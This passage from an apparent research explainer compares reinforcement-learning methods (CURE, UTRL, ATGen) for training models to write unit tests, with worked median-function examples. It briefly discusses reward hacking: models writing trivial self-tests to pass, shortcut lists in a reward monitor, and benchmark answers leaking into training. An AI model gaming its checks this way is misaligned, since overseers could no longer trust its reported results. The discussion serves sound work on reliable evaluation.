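Once the test writer can expose a program's fault, the trainer looks for a program whose fault is harder to expose. It prompts GPT-4o-mini to solve the problem several times and keeps a program that passes the latest test but fails the problem's human-written tests. Li and colleagues wanted ordinary mistakes, so they didn't ask for deliberately deceptive programs. GPT-4o-mini isn't trained during this process, so the faults get harder to expose only through selection.

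The trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct test that exposed the fault in 36.99% of cases, compared with 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier model trained on a fixed set of examples. A version without the search for harder programs also clearly beat earlier methods, so some of this improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. The faulty programs in the evaluation also came from GPT-4o-mini, so the model may do worse on other models' mistakes.

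*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* uses a different order. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, it first trains for tests that agree with a reference solution and then for tests that expose faults. The three methods with results above compare as follows:

| Method | What a new test must do to earn the most | How the trainer checks it |
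|---|---|---|
| CURE | Accept all correct programs and reject many wrong ones | Programs that pass the trusted tests |
| UTRL | Help its suite reject many programs | A reference solution |
| ATGen | Expose the fault in one given program | A reference solution |

### When a harder test is wrong

Rejecting more programs isn't evidence that a test is better. The median test with an expected output of 25 rejects every program, including the correct one. Rewarding rejections alone would teach a model to write wrong tests, which is why all these methods check new tests against something already trusted.

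CURE doesn't need reference code, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that it still depends on reference supervision, because it uses trusted tests to decide which programs count as correct. This limits how far its tests can improve on the trusted ones. Suppose the only trusted test for the median is [3, 1, 2] → 2. All four programs pass it and count as correct, while a fifth program, which returns the first item in the list, fails. A copy of the trusted test would earn +1 for rejecting the fifth program. The better test, [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5, would earn nothing, because it rejects three programs counted as correct. CURE would therefore favour the copy, even though the better test catches a real mistake.

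A reference solution avoids this problem because it gives an answer for any input. But if a coding problem has several right answers, the test writer can earn a reward for rejecting a correct program whose answer differs from the reference solution's. The rewards in UTRL and ATGen also don't check that the input obeys the problem's rules, as the validators in *CodeContests+* do, and agreement with the reference solution is meaningless if the input is illegal.

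Some methods work without trusted tests or code. The survey describes ConVerTest, which runs generated programs and tests against each other and looks for agreement. This can fail when many programs make the same mistake. For example, three of the four median programs return 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so a simple majority vote would choose the wrong answer. StaminaBench has the most reliable source of expected results because the same formal description determines both the requirements and the tests, but few programming tasks come with such a description.

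### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that writes its own tests usually has no reference solution to check them against. If it misunderstands the task, it can put the same mistake into both the program and the test, and the test will pass. For example, if it treats the median as always the item in the middle position, its test will expect that item even when the true median is different.

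The CURE experiments show how unreliable model-written tests can be. Before training, only 26.5% of the tests that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote for LiveBench, a set of coding problems, had the right expected output. Training raised this to 54.8%, and raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate from 27.8% to 73.3%. Current models are much stronger, so their tests are probably right more often. But correct tests can still be too easy, like the ones that agents wrote for themselves in Ma and colleagues' study.

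Agent-written tests are more trustworthy when they start from a confirmed failure, as in Regehr's work on the C compiler, because the right result is already known. A team can let an agent propose tests but add them to the official suite only after checking the expected results, so that unchecked tests never count towards the agent's score.

### Should the tests develop with the model?

The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. For example, the team kept adding new kinds of shortcut to its monitor's list. Another, simpler reason is that GRPO has nothing to learn from a task once every attempt passes. UTRL's test writer likewise stopped improving until it faced a better opponent.

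If the model's programs pass because they are correct, more tests of the same requirements won't help, and the trainer needs harder tasks. If wrong programs are passing, or the model has found a shortcut, the tests need to change. A trainer can find out which is happening by having someone check a sample of passing programs.

Fixed tests are most useful for measurement, because if a suite changes between two evaluations, a difference in scores may come from the tests rather than the systems. A fixed suite also lets other researchers repeat a result. Even StaminaBench, which can generate unlimited tests, used the same 20 scenarios for every agent. But a fixed benchmark can become too easy, and models may see its answers in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

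In training, a fixed standard also keeps a model from making its own target easier. A model rewarded for passing tests it wrote itself could write trivial ones. CURE and UTRL both prevent this while still letting the tests change. CURE scores programs only on the trusted tests. UTRL rewards the test writer for making programs fail, and uses the reference solution to keep it from earning that reward with incorrect tests.

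The experiments give only limited support for the Qwen Team's claim. CURE's generated tests worked about as well as trusted ones for training another model, and UTRL's code writer finished slightly behind the one trained on TACO's fixed tests. These results show that generated tests can come close when good ones are scarce, but not that changing tests is better than a good fixed suite. The experiments also used small models and short runs, while the claim is about models that have outgrown their tests. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a strong model, one with a fixed suite and one with tests that are continually updated, until the fixed-suite copy stops improving. They could then compare both on a separate frozen benchmark.
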